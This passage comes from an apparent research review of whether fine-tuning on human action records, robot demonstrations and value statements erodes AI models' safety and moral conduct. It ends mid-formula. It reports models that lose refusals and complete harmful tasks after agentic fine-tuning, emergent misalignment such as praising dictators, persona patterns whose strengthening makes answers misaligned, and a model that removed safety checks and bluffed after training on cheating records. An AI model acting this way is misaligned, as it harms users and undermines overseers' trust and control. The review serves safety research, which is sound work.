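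Many recent robot controllers start as vision-language models, which are language models that can also process images. Engineers fine-tune such a model on demonstrations until it can turn a camera image and an instruction into movements of a robot arm. A person often provides the demonstrations by steering the arm remotely, so the training data are records of human actions.

In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how this training affects general knowledge. They reported percentage scores for a vision-language model called Prismatic and two robot models that other teams had built from it, OpenVLA and ECoT.

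| Test | Prismatic | OpenVLA | ECoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level questions with images | 35.0 | 26.3 | 26.6 |
| Multiple-choice questions about images | 38.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading text in photographs | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros probably exaggerate the loss. A model that guessed would get about a quarter of four-option questions right, so a score of zero suggests that the robot models had stopped producing usable answers, not that they had forgotten every fact. ChatVLA's developers, who built the 2025 model to hold conversations and control a robot, call this kind of loss spurious forgetting. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) cites ChatVLA as evidence that training on actions can weaken a model's grasp of meaning, and recommends testing what robot models retain.

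Hancock and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of the damage. They rewrote the recorded movements as ordinary text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters", and used LoRA to fine-tune a Gemma model with 12 billion weights. Its score on the university-level questions fell only from 46.0% to 42.7%. LoRA seems to be the main reason, because a comparison version that used rare symbols instead of text kept about as much knowledge. Other designs, such as Knowledge Insulation, protect the language model by blocking gradients from the part that controls movement.

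However, the comparison version made less use of its knowledge. It succeeded 30% of the time when instructed to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who didn't appear in the robot data. The version that wrote its movements as text succeeded 60% of the time. A model can therefore keep its knowledge but fail to use it when acting. The demonstrations in this study were human, but none of the tests concerned morality.

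### Robots that follow dangerous instructions

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robot models would follow instructions that could injure someone or destroy property. The researchers built pairs of simulated scenes that require the same movement, which is dangerous in only one of the two. In one pair, the robot is told to put a power bank on a tray in the first scene and on a cooktop in the second. If it succeeds with the tray but never with the cooktop, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

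The researchers fine-tuned four robot models on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, then tested them on the safe and harmful versions of each task. They counted how often a robot completed the task and how often it reached the point where harm was imminent, such as holding a power bank just above a cooktop. The second count matters because a robot can fail a harmful task without refusing it, for example by dropping a knife while carrying it to a baby.

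Early in training, the models could hardly do either the safe or the dangerous version of a task. By the end, the most capable one, π0, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones, and it came close to causing harm in 61% of the dangerous ones. When the task was to hand an object to a baby, it succeeded 71% of the time with a safe object and 67% with a dangerous one. The clearest exception was microwaving an egg, which all four models completed less often than the safe version. That might reflect caution, or the egg might have been harder to handle.

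The same pattern appeared on a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin in place of the baby. After training on safe demonstrations alone, π0 completed 46% of safe instructions and about 40% of dangerous ones.

Chen and colleagues then tried two defences, one of which was to add refusals to the training data. For each safe demonstration, software generated an example in which the robot received a dangerous instruction, approached the objects and then returned to its starting position. The table shows the share of simulated tasks.

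| Model and training data | Safe tasks completed | Dangerous tasks completed | Harm completed or imminent |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, safe demonstrations only | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| π0, with refusals | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| VLA-Adapter, safe demonstrations only | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| VLA-Adapter, with refusals | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The refusals reduced performance on safe tasks by almost nothing. The remaining failures were mostly on tasks whose safe and dangerous versions looked alike, such as handing things to a baby, which suggests that the models had partly learned to spot dangerous-looking combinations of objects. On the real robot arm, though, refusal training cut dangerous handovers from 82% to zero.

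The other defence left the robot model unchanged and added a separate vision-language model that checked the instruction and the camera image and could freeze the arm. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but missed every threat to property, so it let the robot throw away valuables. It also blocked a third of the harmless tasks in the fire category.

### Lost, or never connected to the arm?

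The experiment doesn't show that the models objected to harming people before fine-tuning, so it can't show that fine-tuning removed such an objection. Early in training, they rarely completed dangerous tasks because they rarely completed any tasks, and their success on dangerous and other tasks rose together.

Another explanation is that the underlying language model could still recognise the danger in words, but that this knowledge never affected the movements. Chen and colleagues similarly propose that training on actions suppresses the relevant knowledge, bypasses it or fails to use it. Their evidence is that the checking model recognised most hazards, but that was a different model, so its answers don't show whether π0 could recognise them. The Ash Ketchum result is better evidence that knowledge can remain in a model without guiding its actions, although it has nothing to do with harm.

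Researchers could settle this by asking each robot's own language model, before and after fine-tuning, whether an instruction is dangerous. If it answers correctly both times, the knowledge was present but never affected the arm's movements. A correct answer only before fine-tuning would mean that fine-tuning damaged or hid that knowledge.

The distinction affects how far these results apply to the privacy assistant. A robot model has to learn a new kind of output, which its moral dispositions may never have governed. The assistant gives its advice in words, and it learned its dispositions from words too. The demonstrations also may not be human behavior, since HazardArena can generate them automatically.

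### Agents trained on web and code tasks

Agents that browse websites or run code allow a clearer comparison, because the original models already refused some harmful requests. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on records of harmless tasks, then tested them on other harmless tasks and on harmful ones, such as buying illegal goods or deleting a critical system file. The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning.

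| Model and type of task | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2 → 22 | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5 → 17 | 27 → 54 | 3 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3 → 7 | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 72 → 72 | 43 → 66 | 15 → 3 |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 23 → 73 | 63 → 72 | 14 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 70 → 85 | 58 → 86 | 6 → 3 |
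| GPT-4o mini, code | 41 → 70 | 30 → 42 | 40 → 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51 → 84 | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 |

The models completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning in all eight cases, but not always because they had become more willing. GLM and Qwen refused slightly more web tasks than before, so they probably completed more harmful ones because they had become better at using websites. Qwen's refusals rose from two to eight, out of only 63 harmful web tasks.

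Llama's results on code are better evidence of a change in willingness. Its success on harmless tasks didn't change, yet it completed many more harmful ones and refused far fewer. But the harmless tasks took place in a simulated household and the harmful ones mostly involved computer systems, so the harmless tasks may have missed an improvement in the skills the harmful ones required. Matched pairs like those in HazardArena would avoid this problem.

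The web agents in the test were also instructed to try their best not to reject a user's demand, which probably kept refusal rates low.

The lost refusals were easy to recover. In a separate measurement, the fine-tuned Llama agent refused none of the harmful web tasks, but strengthening an internal pattern associated with harmful requests raised its refusal rate to 95.9% without changing the weights. Hahm and colleagues found that this pattern still responded to harmful words in the request but was weak at the point where the agent began its reply. By the definitions used here, fine-tuning had masked the tendency to refuse rather than overwritten it.

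Starting every reply with "I can't" also made the agent refuse all the harmful web tasks, but those words almost force a refusal, and success on harmless tasks fell from 22% to 10%. An automated search found openings that raised refusals across the web agents by an average of 68 percentage points and lowered success on harmless tasks by only about 2 points.

The code records all came from language models, not people. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) collected them, 411 from GPT-4 and 6,728 from GPT-3.5 and Claude. The web records probably come from *VisualAgentBench* (2024), for which five researchers wrote programs to solve about 40 types of task and ran them to produce 1,186 examples.

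The study is therefore indirect evidence about human behavior. Still, most of these models refused less often after training, even though the records contained nothing careless or selfish. This may be because the records consisted of tasks that the agent carried out. A log of human clicks could reduce refusals in the same way, in addition to any effect of the gap between what people do and what they endorse.

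### Models trained on human choices

The largest test with real human choices is Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on more than 10 million of them. In an early version of the paper, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), the model did about as well as the original Llama on a condensed set of standard benchmarks and significantly better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human misconceptions. In a set of psychology tasks, all ten measures of its behavior moved closer to those of people.

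So a model can learn to choose more like people without losing general knowledge or picking up more of their false beliefs. But Centaur's training was light, using LoRA and one pass through the data, and most of the experiments were about learning, memory or decisions with little moral content. Centaur appears to have started from a base model rather than a finished assistant, so it would have had few post-training rules of conduct to lose.

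The researchers included an experiment on moral decisions, but only to see how well Centaur predicted people's answers. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) cites later work in which Centaur's moral ratings differed systematically from people's. Neither result shows whether Centaur's own recommendations changed during training. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that models without Centaur's training made comparable predictions on one of its main tasks when given information about the task, so good predictions are weak evidence that a model has acquired human habits of mind.

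*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full test. In the study's data, 132 people each chose which patient should receive the only available kidney in 40 pairs of imaginary patients. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The researchers fine-tuned four models with LoRA on 30 decisions from each person, 3,960 in all, and tested them on each person's other 10.

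Before fine-tuning, the models matched the human choice 54% to 58% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Afterwards they matched it 69% to 77% of the time. Two moral preferences moved towards those in the data:

- The models had chosen the lighter drinker less often than people did, and began to do so at about the human rate.
- They became less likely to choose the patient with fewer dependents, which also brought them closer to people.

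Another version of the experiment let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing. The original models never flipped the coin. The fine-tuned models flipped it fairly often, but they had not learned when people hesitate. More than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

The models learned to hesitate but not the reasons for hesitating, which looks like what one would expect from records that don't include reasons. But people's hesitation may also be hard to predict from the patients' features alone. A simple neural network trained only on these decisions reached 67% accuracy in this version, about the same as the best language model. Keswani and colleagues found that people often change their own answers to such questions.

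The kidney study shows that a few thousand human decisions can change a model's moral choices, but not that the change was for the worse. The participants were making considered judgments about strangers and had nothing to gain, so their choices were probably close to the views they endorse. The models were also tested on the same kind of question they were trained on, and nobody checked whether their honesty, their advice to a patient, or anything else changed.

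Wang, Hunt and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on choices that people made with money at stake. 929 US adults played attackers who could strike one of two defended targets. Each player first estimated how likely each target was to have new security equipment, then decided whether and where to attack. The original GPT-4.1 almost always attacked the target it had rated as more likely to be protected. After fine-tuning on data from about 30 people, a quarter of one experimental group, the model made this mistake much less often and its estimates varied much more.

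In this study, training on human records made a model's actions more consistent with its stated beliefs. Unlike click logs, those records contained the players' beliefs as well as their actions. The researchers compared the model with people on several measures, none of them moral. A natural moral test would have been whether a model trained to imitate attackers becomes more willing to help with real attacks.

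### Training on statements of value

Models can also learn from survey answers, which record what people say they value, not what they do. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) wrote 594 descriptions of ten basic values, such as security and achievement. They had three models rate from 1 to 6 how much each description motivated them. Then, for one value at a time, they changed a model's ratings to 1, kept its ratings for the other nine values, and fine-tuned it on the edited set.

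The effects spread beyond the survey. The researchers gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict, and scored how far each model's verdicts moved toward those expected of someone who cares less about the value it was trained against. After training against security, for example, a model should be harsher on someone who protects their own finances by refusing a friend a large loan. The score for security was 61 for Qwen3, but only 12 for Llama 3.1 and 11 for Falcon3. Training against conformity didn't move any of these models' verdicts in the expected direction.

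Training on statements of value can thus change a model's moral judgments on other subjects, though unevenly. The ratings came from the researchers and the models themselves, not from real people, and the Reddit test measured opinions about conduct. This experiment and the kidney study make it plausible that behavioral data could also change moral judgments. But clicks, unlike survey answers, don't directly show which values to endorse.

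### The missing experiment

The table compares the studies on the points that matter most for the privacy assistant.

| Study | Human actions in training? | Moral measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues | Yes, robot demonstrations | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Probably not | Dangerous instructions |
| Hahm and colleagues | No | Harmful requests |
| Binz and colleagues | Yes, choices in experiments | Predictions of moral choices |
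| Dickerson and colleagues | Yes, hypothetical choices | Same type of choice as in training |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, choices in a game | None |
| Nie and colleagues | No, value ratings | Verdicts on everyday conflicts |

None of these studies trained a model on records of everyday human behavior and then tested its moral conduct outside the training task. Such an experiment would need people who agree to share a log of their actions and say what they think they should have done. Without those statements, researchers couldn't tell which records show people acting against their own views.

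The researchers would start with a finished assistant whose advice and conduct they had already measured. They would then fine-tune separate copies on equally large sets of records:

- the actions as people performed them
- the same situations, with each action replaced by the one the person endorsed
- choices with no moral significance, such as which of two similar routes to take
- the real actions again, each with a label identifying it as a prediction of what this user will do

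Each copy would receive the records in nightly batches, and the researchers would save a version after every batch. They would test predictions, advice and the assistant's own actions separately. For instance, someone might ask the assistant whether to read a privacy notice, and later have it sign up for a service on their behalf. Harmless and harmful versions of each task should require the same skills, as in HazardArena.

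The tests should also include the format of the training data. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned a small model on racist answers about photographs of faces. After the lightest training, the model's average misalignment score was 1 out of 100 on text questions but 39 on unrelated questions with images. An assistant trained on screenshots of phone use could likewise seem unchanged in an ordinary text conversation.

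The number of test questions matters too. Suppose the original assistant gives good advice 90% of the time, and the researchers put n different questions to each version. The standard error of the difference between two versions is then about

SE = √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / n)

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 3 percentage points, the researchers would need a standard error of at most 3/2.8, or about 1.07 points, which takes roughly 1,570 questions per version. Asking both versions the same questions would reduce that number. They would also need to repeat the training several times, since two runs on the same data can give different results.

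Comparing the copies would help to identify the cause of any change:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Advice worsens with real actions but not with endorsed ones | The gap between conduct and endorsed views |
| Advice worsens about equally with all four sets | Fine-tuning itself, whatever the records contain |
| Advice worsens with unlabelled actions but not with labelled ones | The model treats predictions as recommendations |
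| Advice stays the same but the assistant's own actions worsen | A change in conduct that questions about morality would miss |

If something did get worse, prompting, steering and brief retraining would help show whether training on a year of clicks had overwritten the assistant's earlier way of giving advice or only masked it.

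## When training changes what kind of agent the model acts as

If training on clicks led the privacy assistant to act as a careless character, it might stop recommending that people read privacy notices, even if it could still explain why they matter. Its behavior on other subjects could change too, because someone who is careless about privacy may also be careless about money or other people's secrets.

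### Insecure code and the security course

The main evidence that fine-tuning can change what kind of agent a model acts as comes from emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley's team fine-tuned a post-trained model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering questions on unrelated subjects. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions.

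In a control experiment, nearly the same examples presented the insecure code as material for a security course, and training on them had little broad effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code didn't cause the problem either. So the flaws in the code can't explain the change by themselves. A programmer who secretly adds a flaw to a customer's website is untrustworthy in a way that a teacher showing students the same flaw is not.

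The control may not work in every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the course version. A difference in the expected direction appeared only in the first training step, which pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% harder when the code had no educational purpose.

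### From clicks to character

Nobody has shown that action traces cause emergent misalignment. The argument that they could has four premises:

1. Action traces contain conduct that the model's pretraining text calls wrong.
2. The model represents kinds of people, including the kind who would behave this way.
3. Training on the traces changes the persona that the model itself acts as. It doesn't just teach the model that people do this here.
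4. That persona also governs behavior unrelated to the traces.

A small calculation illustrates how much depends on whose conduct the records seem to show. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the assistant is a conscientious character, who would open a privacy policy half the time, rather than a careless one, who never would. If the records show the assistant's own conduct, each policy dismissed unopened doubles the odds of carelessness, and after ten dismissals the probability of the careless character is about 91%. If the records show what users did, the clicks are equally likely whichever character the assistant is, so the odds stay at 99 to 1. Training doesn't actually carry out this calculation, but it could have a similar effect.

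### How much of a log is bad conduct?

Action traces contain some conduct that people condemn in writing, but most entries in a phone or shopping log have no moral significance. That proportion matters because misalignment depends partly on how many of the training examples are bad. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the share that were bad. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was wrong. The toxic-persona pattern, used earlier as an example of steering, became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, too few to produce misaligned answers.

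Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so the bad examples don't have to be shocking. They may not even have to be immoral, since researchers have also produced the effect by training models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on a log of human behavior could therefore have this effect even if the log contains no serious wrongdoing, but it would probably have to contain more than an occasional lapse.

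### Characters the model already represents

OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on the activity of GPT-4o's base model as it processed pretraining text, and obtained 2.1 million patterns. They then selected the 1,000 patterns whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and tested each by strengthening it in the original model.

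Ten patterns controlled misalignment especially strongly. The strongest, the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen joking about the mansions they had fired on. Several others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Weakening these patterns in the misaligned models improved their answers.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports similar patterns in four openly available models. Strengthening one of these patterns, which activates on requests for an "uncensored" or evil assistant, made 62% of a Gemma model's answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on bad examples. Strengthening randomly chosen patterns in three of the models almost never had this effect.

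Nadaf instead had the Qwen model process the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the words of the answer were identical, any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description. Nadaf summarised these differences as a subspace, a small set of directions in the model's activity. The subspaces for four unrelated domains, including code and sports, overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

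These results make it very likely that models represent kinds of people. Nadaf studied only a post-trained model, so that study can't show when the representation formed. OpenAI used the base model, which suggests that much of the representation comes from pretraining.

### Does the model's own persona change?

Nadaf then tested whether the persona subspace was necessary for emergent misalignment by removing it from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after fine-tuning.

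| Fine-tuning on harmful advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed from the activity | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed from the activity | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace removed from the gradient | 26.6% |

Adding the subspace to the activations of a model without this fine-tuning also made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

Removing the same subspace from the gradient had no effect compared with the 26.7% rate without that change. This is probably because many different weight changes can produce the same activity, so training can still use others when some are blocked, whereas removing the activity itself prevents later layers from using it. The two experiments also trained different sets of weights, so each is comparable only with its own control.

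Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from giving the harmful advice it was being trained to give. The removal may therefore have taken away the model's ability to represent any bad character, rather than only stopping the bad behavior from spreading. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after training, misalignment fell by about a third. The persona seems necessary for the change to form, but other parts of the model may help to sustain it.

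OpenAI's researchers rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers and examined the reasoning the models wrote before each answer. The original model's reasoning often referred to its role as ChatGPT, but the retrained models' reasoning sometimes referred to another character, such as a "bad boy". This would be hard to explain if the models had learned only that wrong answers were common in the data.

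A change of character may be only part of the story. To test their view that harmful fine-tuning also makes characters less distinct, Costa and Vicente recorded the activity of a large Qwen model as it took on 1,000 different personas, and measured how many directions the variation covered:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. PR is 4 when four directions have equal variation and 1 when a single direction has all of it. PR was lower after training on insecure code than on secure code, most clearly in the last layers, so the personas had become less distinct.

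In the questionnaire test of GPT-4o described earlier, some repeated answers also varied widely after training on insecure code. They differed by at least four points on a 0-to-5 scale for 109 of 3,000 combinations of person and question, compared with 2 after training on secure code and none before either training. But much of the smaller variation also appeared after harmless training.

The two accounts are compatible, but they lead to different predictions about the privacy assistant. If it has only changed persona, it should play a careful adviser as well as before when prompted to. If its personas have collapsed, it should do this less well. Rao and colleagues found little evidence of stable internal signs of emergent misalignment, so they are more sceptical of both kinds of explanation.

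### How far the change spreads

Even if the assistant's persona changed, the change might not affect everything it does. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this with 822 questions that a model could answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activity on each question was from its average activity on the training examples. After fine-tuning, the model gave less harmful answers to the more distant questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

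The correlation overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions before calculating it and reported the layer where it was strongest. In the datasets of bad advice, the nearer questions also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer harmfully.

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. When they instructed models to be evil, harmfulness didn't fade with distance as it did after fine-tuning, and the average correlation between the two was only −0.08. But the correlation varied widely between models. In Olmo, it was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning. A persona learned from examples might also depend on context, as a person may be ruthless at work and kind at home. The results are therefore better evidence against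 a change that is uniform across contexts than against any change of persona.

If the pattern holds for click logs, the assistant's advice about signing a lease should change more than its advice about grief. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, offer another way to estimate the spread. They found that how often a model shows a trait in the training domain predicts how often it shows the trait elsewhere, across different sizes of Qwen and Llama models. The relation is roughly

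z(outside) = a + b · z(inside)

where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Suppose a is −2 and b is 1. A model that behaves carelessly 84% of the time in its training domain would then do so about 16% of the time elsewhere. If training were lighter and the first rate only 50%, the second would be about 2%.

Changing the learning rate or the length of training reduced the spread of behavior to other domains mainly by making the model learn less of what it was being trained to do. Models trained only in their later layers still learned unsafe behavior in the training domain but showed less of it elsewhere.

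*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses training data closer to action traces. It reports that training models to choose actions in a depressed or paranoid way changed how they interpreted neutral situations, including their views of threat and self-worth. This supports the idea that a model can infer a character from actions alone. But the researchers designed these action patterns to be disordered, and most people's logs are much less uniform.

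Pretraining a model on stories about well-behaved AIs doesn't seem to stop harmful fine-tuning in one area from affecting its behavior in others. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, none was consistently more resistant than the others. After the financial training, even the model pretrained on those stories recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

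The version trained without most text about AI was just as vulnerable, so stories about evil machines are probably not the only source of the bad personas. The remaining text still contained plenty of human villains.

### Bad answers written by people

Almost all the examples that cause emergent misalignment come from language models. In an appendix, OpenAI's researchers tested whether people's mistakes would have the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on ten sets of human-written material, each with 1,876 to 6,000 examples. Three sets were bad: functions with security flaws from real software, poor answers to mathematics questions, and general questions and answers that were broken or violated OpenAI's content rules. The other seven, which included secure functions and good mathematics answers, were harmless.

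Some of the resulting models gave many misaligned answers, but several findings suggest that this was not ordinary emergent misalignment:

- The good and bad sets had nearly the same effect. The bad ones caused slightly more misalignment, but not consistently.
- Misalignment rose together with incoherence, often within 5 to 10 training steps. When the researchers considered only models with little incoherence, misalignment was below 1% for every set.
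- The toxic-persona pattern was not very active.

One model trained on harmless Python functions gave advice that sounded more like an internet forum than a villain. Asked how to keep a neighbor off the lawn, it first suggested a polite request and a sign, and then urinating on the lawn every morning to assert dominance.

The researchers suspect the human wording was the problem, because it differed from what GPT-4o would have written. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote four of the sets, often in ways that were hard to notice, training on them caused less incoherence and misalignment. This fits earlier evidence that models change less when they train on text close to their own output.

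The result was different for a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, with no safety training. It already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and training on harmless human data as much as tripled that rate without making the model incoherent. The harmful answers were mostly the same kinds as before. Human data could therefore amplify a fault an assistant already has, even if it doesn't create a new persona.

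These results don't show that human records are safe to train on. The training data consisted of code and written answers rather than actions, and the bad examples were mostly incompetent rather than malicious. The models may also have become incoherent before a change of persona could show. The researchers say that more clearly malicious human data might still cause true emergent misalignment.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, researchers searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the misaligned personas, and found many stories of villains, domination and abuse. They removed web page clutter from some of these documents and paired each with a question it could answer. For comparison, they had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. The table shows results for the larger Gemma model after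 training on 1,000 examples of each kind.

| Training examples | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents as answers | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New questions and answers from the same documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The synthetic pairs reliably caused coherent misalignment in both models trained on them, but human-written documents didn't in any of the three models tested, at any learning rate. The effect also depended on subject matter, since synthetic pairs based on random documents produced a coherent misalignment rate of only about 4% in the larger Gemma model.

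The experiment doesn't show whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written wording made the difference. The researchers suggest that synthetic examples work by attaching an existing persona to the assistant's role. On this view, training on answers in a villain's voice teaches the model that the assistant is a villain, whereas training on a story about a villain only teaches it what villains do.

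### A questionnaire with extreme answers

A very small dataset can be enough to change what kind of agent a model acts as if the data describes the assistant directly. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on questionnaires that psychologists use to measure narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. The Machiavellianism set had only 36 items, each paired with strong agreement or strong disagreement, whichever indicated more of the trait.

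The researchers tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on other questionnaires, moral dilemmas and opportunities to lie for gain. The table gives averages across the models.

| Measure | Before | After 36 items |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism on a different questionnaire (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 4.22 |
| Endorses harm that does more good than damage | 50% | 71% |
| Endorses harm that common moral theories reject | 22% | 54% |
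| Lies for gain, out of three chances | 1.03 | 1.43 |

Training on the opposite answers lowered the scores for these traits, so the mere act of fine-tuning can't explain the increases. The change was broad but imprecise, since models trained to be narcissistic or psychopathic also scored highest on Machiavellianism rather than on the trait in their training data. In all the tests, the models only had to give a number or choose between two options, which is less demanding than sustained conduct.

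No real person supplied the training answers. Lulla and colleagues separately studied 318 people, whose traits were much less closely related than those in the training answers. For the 277 who completed every task, empathy scores and behavior in the tasks accounted for about 30% of the variation in overall dark traits. For narcissism, the same kind of prediction was less accurate than guessing the average. Fine-tuning on the questionnaires therefore trained the models to be far more consistent characters than most people are.

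### Format, consistency and intent

The Dark Triad items and OpenAI's human data differ in ways that help to show when a change of persona is likely.

One difference is format. The questionnaire answers are written in the first person, as the assistant, while a function from real software does not describe its author. Li and colleagues tested whether format matters by rewriting training examples without changing their content. For instance, they turned false advice about who can donate blood into a function that returned the same false answer. Such changes reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

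A raw click log is even less like an assistant's advice, so it should have a weaker effect on that advice. A developer could remove this protection by converting the log into conversations in which the assistant itself dismisses the notice. The drawback of keeping the log's format is that bad behavior might appear only in requests that resemble the log.

Consistency matters because mixed conduct is poor evidence for an extreme character. Suppose a log records whether people report a billing error in their favor, and 70% do. The table compares three characters by their average loss in nats when predicting the log, where lower is better.

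| Character | Reports the error | Loss on the mixed log | Loss if nobody reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrupulous | 95% | 0.93 | 3.00 |
| Ordinary | 70% | 0.61 | 1.20 |
| Crooked | 10% | 1.64 | 0.11 |

An ordinary person is the best explanation for a log in which people sometimes report the error and sometimes don't. Training on that log would pull a scrupulous assistant towards average honesty, but not towards crime. If the log contained only failures to report the error, a crook would be the best explanation.

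A model that acted as the scrupulous character 71% of the time and as the crook the other 29% would predict single decisions just as well as a model that acted as the ordinary character. Records of several decisions by the same person would help distinguish the two, since a crook who failed to report one error would usually fail to report the next.

The security-course control isolates the effect of apparent intent. Both Betley's examples and OpenAI's human-written functions contained security flaws. A flaw in real software is usually an accident, but an assistant that gives a customer insecure code without warning looks malicious or at least indifferent. Action traces rarely show intent, so the model has to infer it. Dismissing a privacy notice could suggest haste, distrust of the notice or contempt for privacy, and pretraining probably makes haste the model's most likely inference.

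### Where ordinary conduct probably falls

Pooled records of everyday behavior are closer to OpenAI's human data than to the questionnaires. They are mixed, mostly innocent and not in the assistant's voice. If a developer also labels them as predictions of what users will do, they give the model little evidence about itself. On present evidence, training on such records is unlikely to make an assistant act as a malicious character.

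A milder change is more plausible, in which the assistant comes to act more like an ordinary person, who skips notices, puts things off and tells convenient lies. Tests that check whether a model praises dictators would miss this. OpenAI's researchers found something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on records of a model cheating at programming tasks. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it became more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of its goal, and to bluff when it lacked the tools to answer a question.

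Those records came from a model and contained only cheating, so they are a more extreme case than a log of clicks. But they show that bad conduct can spread to related conduct without producing an evil persona. Training on users' reactions could also push an assistant in this direction by rewarding whatever pleases users.

A change of persona may also be easy to reverse. OpenAI's researchers made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, then almost eliminated its misaligned answers by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although some other kinds of bad behavior didn't return fully to their original level. The many decent acts in a mixed log might likewise offset some of the effect of the careless ones. A developer who kept only the records that the model predicted badly could lose that benefit.

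The risk is greater when an assistant learns from one person instead of a crowd, because one person's habits are more consistent than those in a pooled log and the records may include messages written in the first person. If that person lies habitually and the assistant learns to write messages on their behalf, each night's data would fit the same character, much as the 36 questionnaire answers did.

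## How small updates add up during use

After an ordinary fine-tune, the developer can test the finished model before anyone uses it. Nightly training on click logs has no set end, so there is no finished model to test. The 2025 keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* pointed out that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single, unchanging model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* requires a model to stay close to its original level of safety at every step of training, not only at the end. Checking this takes a lot of computation, because the paper's safety measure requires testing many slightly altered copies of the model each time.

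Online training also differs from a single fine-tune in that nobody selects the records before the model learns from them, and the people in the records may be reacting to the model.

### The arithmetic of drift

Suppose one of the assistant's tendencies, such as how strongly it recommends reading privacy notices, varies from answer to answer along a bell curve with a variance of 1. Training moves the center of the curve and leaves its shape alone. The KL divergence between two such curves is

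KL = d² / 2

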